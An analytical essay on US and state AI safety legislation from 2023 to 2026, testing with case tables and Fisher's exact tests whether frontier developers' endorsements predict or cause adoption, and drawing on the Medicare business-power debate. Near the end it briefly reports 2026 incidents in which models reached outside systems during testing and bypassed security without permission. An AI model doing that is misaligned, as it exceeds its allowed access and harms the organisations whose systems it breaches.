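White House opposition explains much of why Congress did not pass these rules in the autumn of 2026. Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail it needed was a strong and smart president. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, who decides which bills reach the floor, said the companies "can self-police", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The House then left for a six-week recess. In June, the head of an AI trade association had told Semafor that a bill could pass if Trump endorsed it and overcame the populists in his own party.

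But White House opposition can't explain the earlier failures. Congress did not pass a licensing law while President Biden was in office, even though he had used his own powers to require safety reports. The moratorium failed even though Trump's administration wanted it.

Divisions within the parties are also part of the reason. Hawley and other Republican critics of the technology industry were reluctant to give AI companies a victory. Many Democrats preferred to wait until after the November elections, when they might control Congress and write their own law. When Semafor asked Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, whether Congress could pass something in 2026, she replied, "It's June." Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September.

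Democrats may benefit from waiting, because they are due to take control of Congress in January 2027. They will still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

The dispute over preemption is probably the main reason, because it divided every serious attempt at a compromise. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) shows that Obernolte and Trahan's June draft already included preemption. The industry and its Republican allies want a federal law in large part to replace many state rules with a national one. Many Democrats and safety groups are unwilling to give up the state laws in exchange.

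The history of the FRONTIER Act fits this explanation well. When the bill included preemption, it had a Republican sponsor and partial support from Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Many Democrats considered it a nonstarter, and Beyer and Jacobs disliked it for that reason, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Now that the bill lacks preemption, it has lost its Republican sponsor, at least formally. Adam Thierer, an analyst who favours light regulation, said there would be no compromise unless Cantwell got serious about overriding state laws on frontier models.

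The Senate had the same problem. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that negotiators had in September, which would override state laws, impose a duty of care on developers and let the government block unsafe models. By the end of the month, it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

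Views on preemption don't strictly follow party lines. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Maloy, the SAFE AI Act's Republican sponsor, liked that the bill left room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, describes the bill as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. Maloy is only one Republican, but her support shows that a bill can attract members of both parties without preemption.

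Disagreement among the developers mattered less. OpenAI was the most supportive of the Senate talks, Anthropic distrusted them, and each then promoted different legislation, so a legislator looking for industry support had no single bill that the developers all backed. But unity might not have helped much. Several of the largest companies wanted the moratorium in 2025, and it still failed. A bill that every developer endorsed would also give senators like Hawley another reason for suspicion.

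### How much does it cost to ask for a law?

A sceptic would say that the developers never really asked. A company that calls for regulation without naming a bill looks responsible but can still object to the details of any bill that appears. The executives who raised their hands for Schumer in 2023 risked very little, and Altman's later reversal on government approval suggests that a company can easily abandon such a request.

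OpenAI's request of September 2026 partly fits this view. The company asked Congress to act before adjourning, though action already looked unlikely, and didn't say which bill to pass. Trump was suspicious for a different reason, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

OpenAI has two good defenses. First, it had already supported Illinois's audit law, which will apply to it, and it later supported a specific audit requirement in a federal bill. Second, it is sensible to wait before endorsing a text that may change. A company that endorsed every line of Obernolte and Trahan's draft when it was first published could have ended up supporting something quite different by the winter. This second defense is weaker now that Congress has three detailed proposals, each of which OpenAI could support or oppose by name.

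Anthropic's experience gives companies a reason to make only general calls for strong national standards, which nobody can examine clause by clause. Once its own proposals were written as a bill, lawyers and campaigners could examine them that way, and within days the company had promised a revision.

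## Does endorsement predict adoption across the cases?

Sixteen proposals had succeeded or failed by early December 2026. Frontier developers formally endorsed nine of them, and all nine took effect, as did three of the other seven. But five of the nine endorsed proposals were pledges or company policies, which take effect because developers accept them. Among binding rules alone, the difference in success between endorsed and unendorsed proposals could easily be due to chance.

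The sixteen cases include two campaigns to halt AI development, because a list of well-known bills would leave out ideas that never reached a vote. A third proposal of this kind, the slowdown AI executives called for in September 2026, is still undecided.

### Pauses and slowdowns

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk signed, but no leading developer backed the letter as a company. No government imposed a pause, and Musk launched xAI that July.

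In the institute's October 2025 statement, signatories including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton went further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks) until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. Again no leading developer endorsed the text, and a year later no government had enacted a ban. But by September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

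The next push came from inside the companies. By 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of frontier developers had signed a public statement on pacing AI development, 267 of them anonymously, according to the list copied in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress, and within nine hours three rivals had publicly agreed with him. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to "pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Musk had also signed the 2023 letter, contrary to Berkowitz's claim that he had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown.

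Amodei wanted developers to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, including offices, badges and company laptops. He also wanted companies to coordinate with the help of democratic governments, which would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, also asked for a national testing law that could block unsafe models.

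The part that each company could carry out alone made some progress, but the coordinated part did not. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised the access, and by mid-November OpenAI had what *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) called "somewhat embedded evaluators". On coordination, Rugaber and colleagues reported that President Trump promised on 29 September never to "stifle" the technology. In late November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was still suggesting how a slowdown might work, using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*).

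Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released new models that autumn. This doesn't prove that nobody slowed down, because Altman had said only that progress should be "slower than it otherwise could be", and outsiders can't observe how fast a company would otherwise have gone.

### The cases in one table

A stance counts if the developer took it in its own name, no later than the day of the final decision. Signing a pledge or writing a policy of the proposed kind counts as endorsing the proposal. A request without a deadline counts as failed if nobody acts on it within a year, so the superintelligence statement counts as failed and the 2026 slowdown request as pending. The table covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, plus Mistral where it played a large part. A company missing from a row took no known position.

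| Proposal | Type | Endorsed | Qualified support, or changes sought | Opposed | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | Voluntary | – | – | – | Failed |
| White House pledges, 2023 | Voluntary | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta | – | – | Adopted, dilution unknown |
| Responsible scaling policies, 2023 | Voluntary | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | – | – | Adopted largely intact |
| Senate licensing outline, 2023 | Binding | – | – | – | Failed |
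| Biden's reporting order, 2023 | Binding | – | – | – | Adopted, dilution unknown |
| EU rules for general-purpose models, 2023 | Binding | – | – | Mistral | Adopted after dilution |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Voluntary | All five, Mistral | – | – | Adopted, dilution unknown |
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Binding | – | Anthropic | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Failed |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Attached to a law | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral | xAI | Meta | Adopted after dilution |
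| SB 53, California, 2025 | Binding | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Adopted after dilution |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Binding | – | – | – | Failed |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Binding | – | – | – | Adopted after dilution |
| SB 315, Illinois, 2026 | Binding | OpenAI, Anthropic | – | – | Adopted largely intact |
| Early-access framework, 2026 | Voluntary | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta | – | – | Adopted after dilution |
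| SB 813 and AB 1405, California, 2026 | Binding | OpenAI, Anthropic | – | – | Adopted after dilution |
| White House accord, 2026 | Voluntary | All five | – | – | Adopted, dilution unknown |
| Executives' slowdown, 2026 | Voluntary | Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI | Google | Meta | Pending |
| FRONTIER Act | Binding | – | OpenAI | – | Pending |
| Five other federal bills | Binding | – | – | – | Pending |

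Several of these codes are debatable. Anthropic's letter to Governor Newsom about SB 1047 counts as qualified support because Anthropic did not ask him to sign the bill. Musk's support for the bill was personal. Counting it as xAI's would change the totals in the same way as counting Anthropic's letter.

OpenAI says that it supported the RAISE Act, and The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* lists the act among the bills that Anthropic backed. Both accounts date from 2026, after Governor Hochul had signed the act, and neither gives a date for the support. Because the support may have come after the signing, the act counts as unendorsed.

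OpenAI announced its support for SB 813 and AB 1405 on the day Newsom signed them, the latest an endorsement could come and still count. The two laws share a row because the legislature linked them, and they count as diluted because SB 813 lost its planned state commission.

OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom counts as a request for changes to SB 53, although it never named the bill. The evidence that Meta opposed the bill is a press account of the lobbying. SB 53 was clearly diluted, but the case that the EU code was diluted is weaker because it depends mainly on how the code treats fundamental rights. Responsible scaling policies count as largely intact because companies weakened them only after adopting them.

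The accord counts as a pledge for now because the companies chose to sign it, but it may not stay purely voluntary. According to Hashim and colleagues, the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire the external auditors they promised.

Three other measures are missing because the 2025 moratorium contained no safety rule of its own, California's AB 1864 puts its new duties on companies other than AI developers, and Anthropic's draft federal bill isn't an outside proposal. The slowdown isn't strictly an outside proposal either, since Amodei runs a developer, but it is included because it helps show what happens when most of the leading developers agree.

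### Working out the rates

Sixteen cases remain after excluding the pending proposals. All nine with at least one endorsement were adopted, as were three of the seven (43%) without one.

Four of the sixteen proposals failed, all of them among the seven that developers had not endorsed. Fisher's exact test gives the probability, p, that chance alone would produce a split at least this unlikely, given how many proposals were endorsed and how many failed. There are 1,820 ways to pick four proposals out of sixteen, and 35 of them include only unendorsed ones. No other split is as unlikely, so p is 35 divided by 1,820, or about 0.02. Researchers often treat a p below 0.05 as unlikely to be chance.

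But the voluntary successes inflate this result, because signing a pledge counts as both endorsing and adopting it. Excluding the voluntary proposals and the EU code, which companies could also refuse, leaves nine binding ones. All three that developers endorsed became law, as did three of the other six. If endorsement made no difference, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would appear nearly half the time (39 of the 84 ways to choose the three failures, p = 0.46).

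A few judgement calls move both results a long way:

| Coding | All: endorsed | All: not endorsed | p | Binding: endorsed | Binding: not endorsed | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main count | 9 of 9 | 3 of 7 | 0.02 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 6 | 0.46 |
| Anthropic's SB 1047 letter counts as endorsement | 9 of 10 | 3 of 6 | 0.12 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 5 | 1.00 |
| RAISE Act counts as endorsed | 10 of 10 | 2 of 6 | 0.01 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0.17 |
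| Both of these changes | 10 of 11 | 2 of 5 | 0.06 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 4 | 0.52 |
| SB 1047 letter and Altman's licensing request both count | 9 of 11 | 3 of 5 | 0.55 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 4 | 1.00 |
| Slowdown counts as an endorsed failure | 9 of 10 | 3 of 7 | 0.10 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 6 | 0.46 |
| Diluted laws count as failures | 7 of 9 | 1 of 7 | 0.04 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 6 | 1.00 |

If Anthropic's hedged letter counts as neutral, the adoption rate for endorsed binding rules is 50 percentage points higher than for other binding rules. Counting the letter as support reduces the gap to 15 points.

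Also counting Altman's Senate testimony of May 2023 as an endorsement reverses the result. The main count excludes the testimony because it called for licensing but endorsed no text, so including it is generous, though not absurd. If both the testimony and Anthropic's letter count, endorsed binding rules succeeded 60% of the time and the rest 75%.

Counting diluted laws as failures leaves only two successful binding rules, Illinois's SB 315 and President Biden's reporting order, one in the endorsed group and one in the unendorsed group. The gap across all cases remains mainly because the pledges still count as successes. If the diluted code and the early-access framework also count as failures, the success rates are five of nine for endorsed proposals and one of seven for unendorsed ones (p = 0.15). Even this count favors the endorsed group, because three of its five successes are pledges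 that may have been diluted.

### Is endorsement necessary?

The EU's rules for general-purpose models are enough to show that a proposal can be adopted without developer endorsement. No leading developer endorsed them and Mistral argued against binding rules, but they still became law in a weaker form.

Biden's reporting order is a weaker example because the companies had already promised something similar and the next president revoked the order. The RAISE Act counts as a third example only under the strict rule about dates.

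Unanimity is certainly unnecessary. Meta refused the EU code and fought SB 53, and both took effect with the support of other developers.

The table better supports a narrower claim, that no binding rule in it is known to have passed largely intact without a developer's endorsement. The EU rules and the RAISE Act both lost requirements, and Biden's order has no earlier public text to compare it with. The only law known to have passed largely intact is SB 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic both supported. But developers also endorsed SB 53 and the two California auditing laws, which lawmakers had cut back, so endorsement does not guarantee that a law won't be weakened.

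### Is endorsement sufficient?

No formally endorsed proposal in the table has failed, which is consistent with the strict claim that endorsement guarantees adoption. This is a weak test, however, because only three of the nine successes were binding. If endorsed bills had just a 37% chance of becoming law, three out of three would still pass about one time in twenty.

The endorsements also came late, and a company that waits until a bill is nearly law will rarely endorse one that fails. Anthropic backed SB 53 after the Senate had passed it without opposition, and OpenAI endorsed SB 813 after the last vote.

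The slowdown is an exception to the rule that voluntary proposals succeed as soon as companies agree to them, and developers' support has not been enough so far. Each company could let evaluators in by itself, but a coordinated slowdown is harder because it requires the others to slow down too. At least one of them, Meta, objects. According to Berkowitz, Amodei also conceded that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects without falling behind.

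The venture capitalist and former White House adviser David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, it would show that their calls for a slowdown were "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season ploy. That is too harsh, because a company can sincerely want a slowdown and still refuse to be the only one to slow down. But it's fair to expect some visible change from companies that asked for a slowdown. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model on 28 September over safety concerns, according to Rugaber and colleagues.

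Developers' support has certainly failed to carry other kinds of proposal, such as the 2025 moratorium on state laws.

### The pending federal bills

Of the six outside bills before Congress, only the FRONTIER Act has even partial support from a leading developer. CBS News reported that OpenAI backed "parts of" the original. Three of the bills would create the blocking power that Heck asked for, but Anthropic is not known to have endorsed any of them.

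If none of the six passes before this Congress ends in early January, the number of binding failures will rise from three to nine. If OpenAI's partial support isn't counted as an endorsement, all three endorsed binding rules would still have succeeded, compared with three of the other twelve, and p would fall to 0.04. If it is counted, the rates would be three of four and three of eleven, and p would be 0.24. Whether the evidence looked convincing would then depend on whether supporting "parts of" a proposal counts as endorsing it.

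The lower figure would be misleading in any case. All three binding rules that developers endorsed are state laws, and no leading developer has formally endorsed a federal safety bill, so adding failures in Congress would largely measure the difference between Congress and state legislatures. Of the two state measures that developers did not formally endorse, one became law and Newsom vetoed the other, SB 1047. That veto is the only difference in outcome between the endorsed and unendorsed state measures.

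### Which cases got counted

Most AI bills attract little attention. Members of both chambers of Congress have introduced dozens, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Even those that cleared committee in the summer of 2026 were slow to reach the House floor. Many are not safety rules for frontier developers, and few drew a public position from a frontier developer. Adding the relevant bills to the cases would lower the success rate of unendorsed proposals. Endorsement would then look like a better predictor simply because developers comment on bills that seem likely to advance.

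The bias can also run the other way. A modest state rule that passed without a fight, and without any developer taking a position, would count as a success without endorsement. Such rules are the hardest to find because journalists and lobbyists write mostly about conflicts.

The cases are also connected. New York's governor rewrote the RAISE Act to match SB 53, Illinois borrowed from both, and companies at Seoul promised to write the kind of policy that three of them already had. Fisher's test assumes the cases are independent, so it overstates the amount of evidence. Counting SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as one endorsed success leaves seven binding cases and a p of 0.43. Counting SB 813 and AB 1405 as two separate successes would lower p from 0.46 to 0.20, but the legislature had tied the two bills together.

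## Does endorsement cause adoption?

Among the proposals already decided, all nine that a frontier developer formally endorsed were adopted, but the endorsements may have done little to cause this. At least four explanations fit the pattern. They lead to different expectations about when a developer would endorse a proposal and what would happen to its text around that time.

| Explanation | Expected timing | Expected content |
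|---|---|---|
| Cover: a developer's support makes it safer for politicians to back a bill | Before the decisive votes, with some opponents then changing sides | No particular change |
| Trade: developers give support in return for a weaker text | Soon after the changes they asked for | Weaker just before the endorsement |
| Anticipation: developers support what they expect to pass | Late, when the outcome is fairly clear | Better for developers than the likely alternative, but not necessarily weak |
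| Shared cause: something such as public alarm moves both sides | Soon after the alarming events, as legislators change their minds too | Stricter, even in bills that no developer endorsed |

A developer's endorsement can give legislators cover. When opponents call a rule unworkable, a legislator can point to a company that would have to follow it and wants it anyway. In a trade, the endorsement also helps the bill, but legislators weaken the bill to get it. With anticipation, the causation runs the other way, because developers endorse a bill when they expect a law to pass. If the endorsement and the bill's passage have a shared cause, the bill might have passed just as easily without the endorsement. More than one of these explanations can be true of the same bill, since a company that expects some law to pass has a good reason to offer its support for a milder one.

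### The argument over Medicare

Political scientists have had much the same argument about the American welfare state. Business groups often endorsed a social programme shortly before it became law. Peter Swenson of Yale concluded that employers' interests largely drove the growth of these programmes. For example, large firms that already paid for pensions could gain if the state took over the cost, because their smaller competitors did not pay for them. Anthropic similarly argued that SB 53 would hold rivals to commitments that Anthropic had already made.

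In *Business Power and Social Policy*, Hacker and Pierson (2002) object that such support may be "reluctant acquiescence in light of a weak political position". In their model, Congress usually chooses between two similar policies. If both are close to what one side wants, the other side can win the vote and still have lost the more important contest over which policies Congress considered. They also warn against inferring a group's original position from its later one, because businesses often come to accept a law they can't repeal. That caution applies to OpenAI's statement, made months after the event, that it had supported SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

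Swenson (2004), in *Yes, and Comparative Analysis Too*, replied with the example of Henry Axel Bueck, who ran Germany's most powerful association of industrialists. Bueck correctly predicted that the social insurance laws of the 1880s would not win workers away from socialism. He supported the laws anyway, and was still praising them two decades later. Hacker and Pierson could explain the later praise as adaptation, but Bueck's support at the time is harder for them to explain.

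Broockman (2012), in *The “Problem of Preferences”*, tested the disagreement by comparing what the same business groups said before and after the election of November 1964. That election gave supporters of Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, the votes they needed to pass it into law in July 1965.

The National Association of Manufacturers had fought Medicare for years. In September 1964 it was still telling its field staff to get as many businesses as possible to lobby Congress against it. A poll of the association's members in January 1965 found them almost unanimously opposed to Medicare in any form. The next month, its supervisor of employee benefits wrote to John Byrnes, a Republican congressman with an alternative plan, listing five features that "can be strongly supported by industry". All five were comparisons with President Johnson's plan, not with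 having no programme.

The US Chamber of Commerce also changed its position. Its witness told Congress in 1964 that more than 90% of the elderly already had adequate care, but in 1965 the same witness agreed that some of them had trouble paying for it.

Swenson took the letter to Byrnes as a sign of real business support. Broockman disagrees, comparing it to a patient asking the dentist for a less painful root canal, which is little evidence that the patient enjoys the surgery.

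Swenson maintained his position in *Misrepresented Interests* (2018), arguing that scholars had relied too much on the official positions of national associations and overlooked business support for moderate reforms. Chapin (2019) agreed, adding that associations often took conservative stands without strong support from their members. Broockman (2019), in *Ascertaining Business's Interests and Political Preferences*, pointed out that the Illinois Manufacturers' Association, whose mild 1965 statement Swenson had cited, had called Medicare "socialistic legislation" in 1964. The wider dispute continues, but Broockman has the better evidence on Medicare because it covers the same organisations, and sometimes the same people, before and after their political fortunes changed.

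Public positions on AI bills can be misleading. A trade association can be more hostile to a bill than its members are. This may have happened in Illinois, where three associations fought SB 315 while OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. A company may also support a bill only because it prefers it to a worse alternative.

### OpenAI's changing position

Broockman's method works well on OpenAI, which took a public position at each stage. In August 2024, when there was still a good chance of a veto, the company opposed SB 1047 outright. A year later, the California Senate had passed SB 53 with no votes against, and OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to let developers comply through European or federal arrangements instead. By the spring of 2026, Congress had twice declined to override state laws, and OpenAI was supporting a state bill with an audit provision.

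OpenAI seems to have been anticipating regulation, and its policy chief, Chris Lehane, came close to confirming this. In Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*, published shortly before Illinois's legislative session ended on 31 May 2026, Lehane said the question in California, New York and Illinois had not been "whether regulations were going to happen or not" but what kind. OpenAI wanted large states to copy one another until their laws amounted to a national standard. Lehane modelled the plan on data privacy, where lobbyists had secured nearly identical laws in many states while Congress passed none.

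A lobbyist has reasons to present a series of setbacks as a strategy. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who had clashed with OpenAI over its lobbying, told Politico that everything before Illinois had looked "extremely reactive and haphazard". Calvin also said the company had worked to weaken both Californian bills and had pressed Governor Hochul to align New York's with California's. Politico's reporters also credited OpenAI's lobbyists with substantial input into the laws that California and New York passed. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one company had outsized influence.

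If Calvin is right, OpenAI helped to weaken bills in two states without publicly endorsing either bill before it became law. That is a problem for the simple version of the trade explanation, because a company that can get its changes without endorsing a bill has no need to offer an endorsement in exchange.

### Which endorsements came in time?

An endorsement can change a legislator's vote only if it comes before the vote.

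| Statement | Date | Stage of the bill | Decisions still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's qualified support for SB 1047 | 21 August 2024 | Amended in committee six days earlier | Final votes in both chambers; the governor |
| Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 | 8 September 2025 | Through the Senate, then amended | Assembly vote; Senate vote on the amendments; the governor |
| OpenAI's endorsement of SB 315 | Spring 2026 | Before the legislature | Final passage; the governor |
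| Anthropic's support for SB 315 | Spring 2026, exact date unclear | Before the legislature | Final passage; the governor |
| OpenAI's endorsement of four California bills | 9 September 2026 | Through both chambers | The governor, at most |

Anthropic sent its letter on SB 1047 to Governor Newsom a week before the Assembly's final vote. The letter doesn't seem to have won over many legislators, since opposition in the Senate grew between the May and August votes. It also failed to persuade Newsom, who vetoed the bill.

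Anthropic's endorsement may have won SB 53 some votes, but the bill didn't need them. A year earlier, the Assembly had passed SB 1047 with 48 votes, even though OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. SB 53, a much milder bill that Anthropic formally endorsed, got 45. Seven members voted against SB 53 and sixteen against SB 1047, but the milder text could explain the difference. Anthropic had a better chance of influencing Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047. But SB 53 followed much of the advice of experts he had chosen himself, which gave him better political cover than a company could.

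Illinois is the best candidate for a developer's endorsement giving legislators political cover. OpenAI endorsed SB 315 while the legislature was still considering it and the bill already included the audit requirement. The House then passed it unanimously. The bill could have lost many votes and still passed, so the endorsement decided the outcome only if it changed many legislators' votes. There is no earlier floor vote that could show whether it did.

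OpenAI may have helped the Illinois bill more by not opposing its audit requirement than through any support it gave. Calvin had expected the company to push for a law without audits, like those in California and New York. If it had, it would have joined the trade associations in opposing the audit, and Governor Pritzker would have had to choose between requiring audits and satisfying a leading developer. A bill that can be blocked at many stages benefits when a powerful company chooses not to oppose it, whether or not the company also endorses it.

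OpenAI's endorsement of four California bills in September 2026 could have influenced only Governor Newsom, and perhaps not even him. Lehane described all four as headed to the governor, but The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* reports that Newsom had signed two of them the day before. Xinhua dates the signing of the two auditing laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, to 9 September, the day of the endorsement. If those are the two and The Next Web has the right day, the endorsement came too late to help them or to count in the adoption rates. The endorsement more clearly preceded the signing of AB 1864, on screening orders for genetic material, which Newsom signed three weeks later. The fourth bill, SB 1119, would protect children who use companion chatbots.

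Developers may have given their support privately before these public dates. OpenAI signalled its support for SB 1119 before it formally endorsed the bill, and legislators may have known about other endorsements in advance. But companies sometimes privately resist regulation that they support in public.

### Did the text get weaker first?

Anthropic's negotiations over SB 1047 come closest to an open trade, since the company named its terms in advance and gave qualified support after getting many of them. Broockman describes a similar tactic, in which a group that likes a proposal withholds its approval to get a better version. The tactic improved the bill from Anthropic's point of view, but the bill still failed.

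The legislature narrowed SB 53 the week before Anthropic's support became public. This timing is consistent with Anthropic having offered its endorsement in exchange for the cuts, but nobody has published evidence that it did. Anthropic might instead have expected the bill to pass and waited for the final text before endorsing it.

Trade is a poor explanation for SB 315, which kept its audit, and it can't explain why OpenAI asked for an extra duty in California. According to Lehane, the company wanted developers to notify any organisation if their models bypassed its security without permission and then reached its protected systems or confidential information. The Next Web describes OpenAI as pushing to toughen a law it originally opposed.

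The Next Web argues that OpenAI mostly asks for measures that large developers already take but smaller companies would need to hire staff to carry out. This resembles Swenson's account of employers and pensions. The argument is less convincing for the state laws, because their heaviest duties fall only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A new competitor would be exempt from those duties until it was large.

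Hacker and Pierson's idea of a range of options suggests that developers may also have a subtler influence, over which proposals legislators consider. By 2026 Illinois was choosing between a law like California's and the same law with an audit added. SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models was no longer under serious discussion there. OpenAI supported the stricter option, but both were much closer to its preferences than SB 1047, which it had helped to defeat in 2024.

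### Power without an endorsement

Developers can influence a bill without taking a position on it. Hacker and Pierson distinguish instrumental power, which comes from lobbying and donations, from structural power, which comes from officials' fear that businesses will invest elsewhere. Structural power is greater in a state than in a country because companies can move between states more easily than between countries. They found that in the decades before the Great Depression, American states passed social legislation mainly when employers supported it or had little to lose. By 1929 only six states had pension laws, and those were largely symbolic.

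Lehane told Politico that Newsom and Hochul were particularly sensitive to the risk that an overly strict law would cost their states a share of the AI economy. If so, each governor might have wanted a lighter bill even if developers had taken no position. This would also help explain why stricter bills passed comfortably in both legislatures and then met resistance from the governors, who are more likely to be blamed for the state's economy.

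Business influence also depends on an issue's salience, or how much the public cares about it. In *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, Culpepper (2010) summarises a study of corporate takeover rules in Europe and Japan: "business power goes down as political salience goes up". A decade later, Culpepper found that quiet lobbying on obscure issues was still thriving despite the rise of populist politics.

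Much of the record on state AI laws fits this. Legislators passed the bills in public votes, but many of the deepest cuts to those bills came from private negotiations, such as Hochul's rewriting of the RAISE Act. SB 1047 fits less well, because its opponents won even though it was the most widely discussed state AI bill of its time and polls showed strong support for it.

A united industry can also lose. *American Business and Political Power* (Smith 2000), a study of lawmaking since the Second World War, found that business loses legislative battles unless the public is on its side. The issues that unite companies, such as tax and pollution, also attract the most press coverage, so politicians have to answer to voters on them. In 2025, for example, the Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws that several of the largest developers wanted. Smith's evidence suggests that a bill endorsed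 by every developer would still need public support.

These findings come from other industries, but they rest on far more cases than exist in AI safety. According to American Affairs, Smith examined well over 2,000 issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce had taken a position. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2000) report over 190 interviews on 60 issues from a project on how interest groups affect policy. With only nine binding AI rules, we can't separate the effect of an endorsement from everything else that differed between the rules.

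### Have companies captured AI policy?

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues looked for industry influence before most of these bills existed. Wei, a fellow at the research organisation RAND, conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. None of the interviewees worked for a developer of general-purpose models.

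The study defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. By this definition, a weak law that legislators would have written anyway is not capture, and neither is heavy lobbying that achieves nothing. Most interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured, although many worried about how much influence the industry had. They feared weak rules, or none, more than strict rules designed to keep out competitors.

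Agenda-setting, or influencing what policymakers discuss and which solutions they consider, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence through academic research in 10, and control of information in nine. Only four interviewees considered donations and gifts important at the time. The experts mentioned Anthropic's responsible scaling policy and the White House pledges as examples of agenda-setting. State laws later required developers to publish similar frameworks. This kind of influence happens before anyone writes a bill, so a timeline of endorsements misses it.

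The interviewees disagreed about why companies support regulation. A policy analyst thought some cared about public safety. A former congressional staffer thought large companies wanted to turn their existing practices into law, so they could avoid new costs while their competitors had to catch up. Wei and colleagues recorded experts' impressions, which aren't enough to establish the motive behind a particular endorsement.

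For *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) analysed 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters, and found 249 instances of what they regard as mechanisms of capture. The most common involved shaping public debate and evading or disputing existing laws. The companies and their allies most often justified themselves by arguing that regulation stifles innovation. The researchers want policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, but they don't try to measure how much of it occurs. They counted tactics that journalists reported, which doesn't establish that any of those tactics changed a law.

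### What changed in 2026?

OpenAI said it had changed its mind about some of the California bills because of a jump in AI capabilities. Lehane cited the abilities of the company's new model, Astra, and evidence that AI agents could do research tasks that would take a skilled person several days. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had also called for "extreme caution". If legislators were reacting to the same developments, the endorsements and the laws could have a common cause.

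The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in late May, so that summer's security incidents, in which models reached outside systems during testing, can't explain its vote or the endorsements that preceded it, although The Next Web noted that the notification rule OpenAI was requesting would cover exactly this kind of incident. Models' growing capabilities might explain both the vote and the endorsements. Politico reported that spring that concern was rising as developers released models that could help people carry out destructive cyberattacks.

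In California the incidents came early enough that they could have affected the vote on SB 813, and opposition in the state Senate was gone by the final vote on 30 August. But the bill had also lost its planned state commission by then, so some opponents may have been persuaded by that change rather than the incidents.

Proposals that developers did not endorse are better evidence for a shared cause. By December 2026 Congress had three bills that would let the government block dangerous models, and no leading developer is known to have fully endorsed any of them. Their sponsors evidently did not need a developer's endorsement to propose stronger rules.

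Public opinion is a less convincing explanation if it means approval of regulation. SB 1047 and the RAISE Act both polled well, but Newsom vetoed the first and Hochul rewrote the second. How much people cared may have changed by 2026, and Culpepper considers this the important part of public opinion. According to Politico, OpenAI hoped that relatively strong state rules would help halt or reverse growing public opposition to AI. This gave the company a reason to respond to public concern regardless of any bill's prospects. Broockman notes a similar suggestion that businesses may have warmed to Medicare because Americans in general did.

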